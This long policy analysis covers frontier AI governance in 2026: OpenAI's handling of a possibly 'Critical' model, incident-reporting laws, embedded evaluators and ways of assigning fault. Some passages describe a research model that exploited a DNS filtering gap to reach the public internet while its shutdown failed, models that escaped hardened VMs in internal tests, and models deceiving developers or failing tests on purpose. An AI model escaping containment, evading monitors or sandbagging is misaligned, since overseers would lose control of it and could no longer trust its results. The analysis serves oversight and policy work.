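On a strict reading, OpenAI did not keep the promise in its framework to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard. In August the published framework had no such standard and OpenAI was still rewriting it, yet some Astra training continued throughout. Fortune also read the policy as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold, so that the company would have time to work out further safeguards.

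On the more lenient reading, the duty to halt arose only around September 1, when OpenAI determined that Astra was Critical. Before that, it had said only that it couldn't rule this out. By then it had also set new requirements for isolation, networks and monitoring. If those requirements count as the Critical standard, OpenAI had already met the condition for resuming when the duty to halt arose, and every earlier pause went beyond what the framework required.

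The wording helps OpenAI in two other ways. The halt clause appears in a column headed "safeguard guidelines", which sounds less binding than the main text. The clause also requires OpenAI to specify the standard, and the company's August 7 announcement did list types of control that Astra work had to meet. A complete stop, if it had included testing, would also have prevented OpenAI from finding out whether the model was Critical.

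That last point justifies continued testing, but not continued training. The argument from dates is also weak, because it would let a company train a model that is probably Critical for weeks by postponing the formal decision. OpenAI itself treated August 7 as the day stricter rules began to apply. On August 18 it said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident, so it is unclear how much of the standard existed on August 7.

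OpenAI's conduct fit the framework's purpose, which is to keep a dangerous model under adequate safeguards during development, but it fell short of the ordinary meaning of "halt further development". OpenAI could have settled much of the dispute by publishing a dated Critical standard before any Astra training resumed, so that outsiders could compare the work with it.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping". Companies preferred the term "pacing". Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

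### The September pause

OpenAI's next pause was broader, although no new capability finding prompted it. On September 20, an internal research model practicing search tasks in RL was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to send a research question to a chatbot on the public internet.

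The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rules, staff should have paused the run within half an hour of the alert unless they could show that the alert was false.

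OpenAI stopped the affected run that day and later extended the pause to all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It announced the wider pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking its own defenses again to look for others. It ended the pause on October 1 but did not resume training the model that got out. Instead, it planned a new run with changes intended to make the model better behaved.

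IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation. The company's safety case, its argument for why the run was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected the connection, but this was of limited use because the shutdown didn't work.

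In August, OpenAI let some work continue on a model that might be able to attack many of the world's best-defended systems, but in September it stopped nearly all work at that level of capability after a model reached a chatbot. The difference makes some sense, because the August finding concerned one model, while a hole in shared defenses could affect every run behind them. A containment failure is also easier to prove, since network records show the connection and nobody has to interpret a phrase like "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI could also tell when it had fixed the hole, whereas Astra's hacking ability would remain.

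The September pause was unrelated to the promise to halt at Critical, so a developer that relied only on capability thresholds would have had no rule requiring it. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

### OpenAI's training rules by November 2026

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation for frontier RL runs, ideally a full safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wanted to apply the idea earlier, to training itself.

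A safety case for an RL run might claim that the model can't harm anyone outside the company, and support this with narrower claims, for example that the training computers have no route to the internet and that staff can stop the run quickly. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempted escapes or timed shutdown drills. The September incident shows why the drills are needed, because a safety case that covered detection but simply assumed the shutdown would work would have failed at the shutdown. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new behavior emerges with each level of AI capability.

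The company also moved frontier training and testing offline. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is better for OpenAI to find such holes itself, but the results also mean that its hardened defenses still had them.

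Under the rules it published on November 18, OpenAI contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. Monitoring automatically stops a training job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. These protections apply to frontier training generally, so they don't depend on OpenAI noticing that a model has become Critical. They would have covered Astra in the days before anyone saw its test results.

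In response to the failed shutdown in September, which had left the model running, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room on November 9. It connects to every research workload that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system keeps working when other systems fail, and if it goes down itself, the models stop.

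The 35 seconds begin with the decision, so the total delay still depends on how fast the monitors and staff respond. With September's alert and acknowledgment times, the model would have had up to 18 minutes on the internet before the 35 seconds began, compared with almost three hours in the actual incident. In 18 minutes, an agent producing 100 tokens a second could write more than 100,000 tokens, enough for a good deal of hacking. An automatic stop avoids the wait for a person, but the monitor still has to detect the connection first.

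## Who must be told, and how soon

OpenAI told the public about Astra within a day of concluding that it could not rule out a crossing, although no reporting law clearly required it to.

A developer might have to report that it is planning a training run, that a model has crossed a threshold, or that a model has been involved in a harmful incident. Legislators have written rules mainly about incidents, with a few about planned runs and almost none about crossings. A hypothetical example makes the laws easier to compare. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Partway through RL, tests show that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Only the developer's staff have access to the model, and it hasn't harmed anyone.

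### Planned runs

The EU has the clearest rule about planned runs. Article 52 of its AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model meets the 10^25-operation threshold or the developer knows it will. Developers budget their computing in advance, so the notice can fall due before training ends. If the developer in the example plans to offer its model in the EU, the Commission should already know a large model is coming. But this duty depends on computing power, so the developer doesn't have to send another notice when its tests reveal a dangerous ability.

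In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state will learn which companies build these models, but not when a run starts, how large it is or what the developer expects from it.

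At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and to share with governments what they couldn't publish. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could disclose before a run, including the expected dates, the computing power, a description of the training data, and the names of the testers and how long they will have to test. The company would also state what capability level it expected and whether the model would approach a threshold.

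Governments could check these items against each other. A company that planned to use ten times as much computing as before, but predicted no new abilities, would need to explain why. Belfield accepts that surprises will still happen, so he wants companies to describe in advance how they will watch for them. The paperwork should cost little compared with the run, since companies already have the information. But dates and computing budgets could help competitors, and security details could help thieves, so Belfield would have companies share some of this only with governments.

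A government with such a forecast could tell how surprising the model in the example was, and could have testers ready before training finished.

### Incident deadlines

California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
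- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade human control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. So a cyberattack in which a human hacker closely directs the model would usually fall outside the definition.

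A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories but allows only 72 hours to report. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. This makes it hard for a company to gain time by postponing its formal decision, which some safety frameworks allow.

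Illinois also set a 72-hour reporting deadline. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's.

In the EU, the deadline depends on the harm. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A company must send its first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

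The European category for cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, so it could cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face even if nobody was injured. In California, that break-in would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The penalties are small relative to a large developer's annual revenue. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of that revenue, and New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The federal government may also challenge the state laws, because President Trump has directed federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome. DWT regards the New York and California laws as likely targets.

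### A dangerous model that hasn't harmed anyone

The model in the example hasn't injured anyone or damaged anything, so in California crossing the threshold could count as an incident only under the category for deception. That category covers what a model does, and a model that openly attempts a hacking test and scores well hasn't deceived anyone.

The answer might change if the model had deliberately failed earlier tests. SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out, but an ordinary hacking test isn't designed to do that. The developer would still have to judge whether the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

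It's also uncertain whether an unfinished model is covered. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, including any used for RL. If the developer plans to use 2 × 10^26 and finds the ability after 6 × 10^25, the definition, read literally, doesn't yet apply. But a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that legislators meant to include unfinished ones. A model that never passes 10^26 falls outside the reporting duty on either reading, however dangerous it is.

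The reports on internal use are more likely to cover the example. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. If staff already use the model as a coding agent, and the developer has assessed whether the model could break out and attack other systems, the summary should include that assessment.

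If the model is still in training, the developer could argue that nobody is "using" it yet. Two features of the law support this argument: it doesn't define internal use, and its definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately. But the law also requires safety frameworks to address internal-use risks such as a model circumventing oversight, which can happen during RL. The law's purpose favors including the model, but its wording gives a reluctant developer a respectable argument for leaving it out.

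Even if the duty applies, the report may arrive late. If a discovery is equally likely on any day of the quarter, the average wait is about 45 days and the longest is about three months. OpenAI determined that Astra was Critical only 25 days after its first announcement about the model. The developer can also choose a different "reasonable" schedule by telling the office in writing.

A developer that hasn't assessed the risk has no assessment to summarize. It may also be violating its own framework, and California can fine it for that too. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is its Frontier Governance Framework, so California can't directly enforce the promise to halt in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this way.

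SB 53 also requires a public report on a model's risks, but only when the developer deploys the model. Giving it to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment. The developer in the example could therefore legally say nothing to the public for the rest of the run. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

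New York's rules lead to nearly the same result, but the state must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than a quarterly one. Unlike California's office, New York's financial regulator also has broad power to make rules under the act. It could clarify that internal use includes RL, which would remove much of the doubt about the example.

The Illinois law's definitions closely follow those in the other two states' laws, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the answer there is probably the same. It also requires annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could discover a crossing that the developer had kept quiet about, but perhaps not until a year after it happened.

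| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Must the developer in the example tell anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | It must give notice of the model's size, but not of the dangerous ability |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably, in a confidential quarterly summary, if staff use the model and the developer has assessed the risk |
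| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in California, but the state must approve any slower schedule |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably as in California |

### Arguments for and against early disclosure

When one developer discovers a dangerous ability in a model, other developers' models may soon have it too. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills surprised Anthropic in April 2026, and Astra surprised OpenAI four months later. A quick warning gives other developers a reason to test for the same ability and improve their security before their models have it.

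The people who defend computer systems also need time to prepare. Suppose a rival will release a similar model with weak safeguards in 16 weeks, and software companies need 12 weeks to find and repair the flaws it could exploit. If the first developer warns them after one week, they'll finish with three weeks to spare. If the developer waits until it releases its own model in week 8, they'll finish in week 20, and attackers will have had four weeks with the rival's model.

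Disclosure also lets outsiders check the response. OpenAI published dates and described what it was pausing, and without those details people could not have argued about whether it had really halted Astra's development.

However, competitors learn from an early announcement that the ability is achievable, and thieves learn which company's weights are worth stealing. The risk of theft may be highest just after the discovery, before the developer has tightened its security.

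The first evidence may also be wrong. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, 10 of which are past the danger level. The test catches nearly all of those 10 but also flags 9 of the other 90, so almost half of its alarms are false. If the developer announced every alarm, people would soon stop taking its warnings seriously. Applying safeguards after a false alarm takes time and money, but a false public warning can also cause panic and is hard to take back.

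A developer may also worry that disclosure will lead to restrictions on its model, while a competitor that stays quiet escapes them. This worry gives it a reason not to run tests whose results it would have to report. Requiring tests on a fixed schedule would help, as would leniency for developers that report themselves.

### Whom to tell first

These objections apply most strongly to a detailed public announcement. A government office can keep a report confidential, so the developer can warn someone without publicizing the ability. The office can also ask other developers whether they have seen the same thing, and warn hospitals or power companies without naming the source. But it can't remove developers' fear of restrictions, because it belongs to the government that might impose them. It also needs staff who can judge a technical finding. California sends these reports to an office that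 handles emergencies, while New York chose a financial regulator with almost a decade of experience enforcing cybersecurity rules.

Other developers could act on a warning fastest, but they also have the most to gain from learning what a competitor's model can do. Belfield notes that privately sharing commercially sensitive information between competitors can raise problems under competition law, and suggests sharing only what is necessary or going through a third party or a government. For most purposes, the first developer would only need to tell the others to test their models for the ability now, without explaining how it trained its own.

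Independent evaluators are best placed to assess weak evidence. They can repeat the tests and tell the developer and the government how much to trust the result, but they can't order anyone to act on it.

Only disclosure to the public lets customers, journalists and voters hold the company to its promises. State reporting laws give them little information. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and a state office will publish only anonymized totals once a year, starting in January 2027. New York's annual reports begin a year later.

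A sensible developer would tell a government office and an evaluator within days, without waiting for a formal determination. It would contact software companies as soon as it had specific flaws for them to fix, and ask the government to alert other developers. It would tell the public as soon as an evaluator had checked the evidence or the developer had changed its plans because of it. The public announcement would leave out anything that would help an attacker. None of the four laws requires this sequence.

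### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators need timely access to a model to check a crossing, and they need the developer's permission to publish what they find. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR prepared a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR designed this exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model, so a later round could include a model like the one in the example.

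Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as employees. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic came close to this in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

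In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behavior, and Goodfire specializes in analyzing what happens inside models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the same.

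Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the group's planned six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had crossed a threshold, it couldn't tell the public, but it would give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could then press the company to act or disclose.

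Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

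Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called the company's right to explain limits on its access an essential part of the agreement. Apollo has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. It is useful for the public to know that the evidence will be incomplete, but disclosure doesn't supply the missing evidence.

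METR's first assessment will examine OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including saved copies of the model from different points in training, which is the right stage to notice a crossing. However, METR will mainly look for misaligned behavior, so it could miss a model that has become very good at hacking without misbehaving.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants evaluators to give it time to fix problems before they publish. Such a delay makes good sense for a flaw in the company's defenses that an attacker could use. The case for delay is weaker when a model has crossed a safety threshold, because OpenAI can't quickly remove the ability and outsiders may need the time to prepare.

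The federal government has encouraged outside checks but has not required them by law. On September 29, six US companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Whether this improves disclosure will depend on whom the auditors are allowed to tell about their findings.

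### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

If a developer doesn't disclose that a training run crossed a threshold, its employees may be the only people who can report it. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's safety and reporting rules. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, but doesn't have to prove it.

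These protections are broader than the developer's own reporting duties. They don't require an incident, and they apply to risks from foundation models of any size, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. An employee in the example could therefore warn the Attorney General while the company had nothing to report. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the employee monthly on any investigation. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

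But this chapter protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the test results by chance might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois also has whistleblower protections, but the final New York act has none, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

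On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

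The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. Korbak could have been doing assigned work with METR and still have shared something that OpenAI's policies prohibited. OpenAI could also have enforced a genuine policy more harshly because the information was embarrassing. To judge between these possibilities, outsiders would need to see what the researchers shared, what the policies allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

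The dispute also exposes a gap in SB 53. The law protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, an employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators, though they may be best able to judge whether an employee's concern is justified.

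## Accident, negligence and defection

Outsiders who learn of a crossing also need to know how it happened. A careful but unlucky developer and one that hid the crossing for months may have equally dangerous models, but they don't deserve the same treatment.

### Four grades of fault

If a model gains a dangerous hacking ability in the tenth week of an RL run, events could unfold in at least four ways.

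In a *blameless accident*, the developer took reasonable care and the model crossed the threshold anyway. The developer had forecast that the model would stay below the threshold, tested it every two weeks, found the ability in week 11 and restricted the model the same day.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. The developer planned the same tests but skipped several because its staff were busy, so it found the ability only in week 16. Nobody had suspected it before then.

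In *willful blindness*, someone suspects that a run has crossed a threshold and avoids finding out. For example, a researcher reports in week 11 that the model broke into a server it shouldn't have been able to reach, and a manager cancels the next test because a bad result would delay the release. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is very probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Courts generally treat such a person as if they had known.

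*Defection* means knowingly breaking a commitment for advantage, or hiding a breach. For example, the developer finds the ability in week 11, keeps training without the safeguards it promised so that it can beat a rival, and leaves the result out of its report.

Intent can change how people describe the same conduct. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately carried out an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. Chaudhry said people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and that it would probably be a federal crime.

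A developer can become more culpable after the crossing. A careful company that crosses a threshold by accident defects if it then conceals what it found. Outsiders therefore have to judge the developer's response separately from the crossing.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

| Evidence | Blameless accident | Negligence | Willful blindness | Defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before the run | A dated, reasoned forecast put the model below the threshold | No forecast, or one that overlooked obvious warnings | Staff expected a crossing, but managers avoided asking for a forecast | The company expected a crossing and told outsiders otherwise |
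| Testing schedule | The developer kept to a sensible schedule | Tests were late, weak or missing | Someone canceled or weakened a test for fear of the result | The tests worked, and the company hid the results |
| Time from first signal to action | Hours or days | Weeks, because staff missed or misunderstood the signal | Weeks, while managers avoided following it up | No action until someone exposed the crossing |
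| Use of the model afterwards | Only with suitable safeguards | Normal use until somebody noticed | Normal use despite suspicions | Continued use for advantage |
| Candor | A prompt report that includes the company's own mistakes | A late or incomplete report, later corrected | Few written records and evasive answers | False statements or concealment |

A wrong forecast is weak evidence of fault, because honest forecasts of a single ability often miss by a wide margin. Several errors in the same direction are more suspicious. If a developer's forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, five underestimates in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. But one unexpected improvement in training methods could make all five too low, so the pattern justifies asking the developer questions but doesn't prove dishonesty. Forecasts are useful as evidence only if the developer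 can't change their date later. It could ensure this by giving a copy to an outside evaluator before the run.

Testing dates and computing records that show when staff used the model are easier to check than the time from first signal to action. Measuring that time requires people to agree on what counted as a signal, and an alert that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of hundreds that day.

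Willful blindness is the hardest grade of fault to prove, because a careless company and one that deliberately avoids bad news may both lack a test result. Investigators would look for a stated reason for canceling the test, or for a pattern of canceling only tests that threatened a release. They usually need internal messages or a witness to find either, so whistleblower protections matter.

### How much care is reasonable

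Courts have long had to decide how much care is enough. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York Harbor, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, the federal judge Learned Hand asked whether its owner should have kept someone on board. Hand expressed the answer as a formula. An owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which:

B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident, and L is the size of the loss. Since few precautions are perfect, P should be how much the precaution would reduce the probability of the accident.

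Suppose a developer skips a $2 million test that would have eliminated a 0.5% chance of a $1 billion loss. The test was worth 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million, so skipping it was negligent. If the test would have caught the problem only a third of the time, it was worth about $1.7 million, less than it cost, and skipping it was not negligent.

The burden can be large. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stronger security for training and testing took "substantial engineering work". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported a 20% overhead for the company's new monitoring. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on running a model during training would pay $20 million to monitor it. The monitoring would pass Hand's test if it averted at least a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss.

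Delay also causes losses, but a company's estimate of them may overstate the loss to the public. If a rival sells a similar product in the meantime, the rival gains much of what the delayed company loses, and the public loses little.

The main objection to using Hand's formula for AI is that nobody knows P or L. One expert might put the chance of disaster at 0.01% and the loss at $100 million, which makes a perfect precaution worth $10,000. Another might say 5% and $100 billion, which makes it worth $5 billion. If a company skipped the $2 million test and was sued, both sides could find a respectable expert to support them.

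The formula still works for very cheap precautions. A $50,000 check that a test computer has no route to the internet is worthwhile if it averts a 1-in-20,000 chance of a $1 billion loss. A court can also use the company's own judgment. A developer that wrote in its safety framework that a risk justified a particular test has, in effect, already decided that the test is worth its cost. But relying heavily on such statements would penalize companies for writing demanding frameworks.

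Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so a court doesn't have to decide how much care was reasonable. The developer has to estimate the risk, and it usually knows more about its model than a judge does. It also has a reason to consider whether to do the training run at all, because even perfect care won't protect it from paying.

Strict liability works badly if a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion in harm. The company can lose only $50 billion, so its expected loss is $500 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on removing the risk, even though that would prevent $5 billion in expected harm. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could price the risk.

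Liability for harm also doesn't cover threshold crossings that haven't hurt anyone. When harm has occurred, lawyers often argue both negligence and strict liability. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT includes claims for both, PPC Land (2026) reported.

### Fines that discourage testing

A government could instead fine developers for the crossing itself, regardless of fault, but that would give them a reason not to look.

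Suppose the fine is 100 and a model has crossed the threshold. If the developer tests the model, it has a 90% chance of finding the crossing, which it then reports. If it doesn't test, outsiders have a 20% chance of finding the crossing. The developer's expected fine is therefore 0.9 × 100 = 90 with testing and only 20 without. A dishonest developer could also test the model and hide the result, and its expected fine would still be 20.

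If the fine is 10 for a crossing the developer discloses and 200 for one it conceals or fails to look for, testing costs about 9 and not testing costs 40.

| Fines | Test and report | Don't test | Test and hide the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for any crossing | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 if disclosed, 200 otherwise | 9 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 if disclosed, 200 otherwise | 27 | 40 | 40 |

These figures exclude crossings that the developer's own test misses but outsiders find. Including them would add 2 to the cost of testing under the flat fine and 4 under the other two schemes, which wouldn't change the ranking.

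The very low fine for disclosure gives a developer less reason to avoid crossing the threshold. A developer that would have expected to pay 20 for a crossing under the flat fine now expects to pay 9. With a fine of 30 for disclosure, it expects to pay 27, which gives it more reason to prevent a crossing than the flat fine did, and testing still costs less than not testing.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analyzed this kind of bargain in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They showed that a government can offer people who report themselves a fine equal to, or slightly below, what they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. In the example, that is just under 40 (20% of 200). People then have as much reason as before to obey the law, but the government spends less on investigations because it doesn't have to search for those who come forward.

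In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people know that they have broken the law. An AI developer may have to pay for a test to find out, so the discount has to be larger. Suppose each unit of the fine is $1 million and one model in ten crosses the threshold. With a fine of 30 for disclosure, testing saves the developer an average of 0.1 × (40 − 27), or $1.3 million, in fines per model, which is less than the $2 million cost of the test in the earlier example. With a fine of 10, the saving is $3.1 million, which more than covers the test.

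Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations. Under its audit policy, as revised in 2000, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks can avoid all of the part of the penalty that is based on the violation's seriousness. It generally has to report the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60. A company that finds the violation by chance but meets the other conditions gets 75% off that part. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. The company gets no reduction if the government or someone else was already about to discover the violation, or if the violation caused serious harm.

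Much of this would suit AI. The larger discount for systematic checks would reward developers that test on a schedule, and taking back the savings would keep a company from profiting from a model it should have restricted. OpenAI's announcement about Astra would probably have qualified, because the company found the evidence in its own tests and disclosed it promptly. The Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't have qualified, because the victim disclosed it first.

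The agency's rule on repeat violations would need to change. The agency generally refuses leniency to a company that had the same or a closely related violation at the same site within the previous three years. AI developers release new models every few months, so a developer might unexpectedly cross a threshold twice within three years and be refused leniency the second time. A better rule would refuse leniency only when the developer had failed to fix the cause of the earlier crossing.

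### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The two disagreed over whether those safeguards, which protect against misalignment, were needed only for models with long-range autonomy.

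OpenAI had raised the issue itself in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model on February 5. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had always meant the narrower rule and would clarify this in future versions.

Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

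The Midas Project also made an argument that works even under OpenAI's reading. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench's command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project said this evidence couldn't prove that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of independent work.

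OpenAI applied different standards of proof to hacking and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in hacking because it couldn't rule out that level, although it had no definitive evidence. For long-range autonomy, it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had the ability, so it left out the safeguards. If it had applied the rule-out standard to autonomy too, it would have needed much stronger evidence to leave out those safeguards.

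The published tests of autonomy gave mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI's position. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours and 50 million tokens. OpenAI itself wrote that the results of its simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

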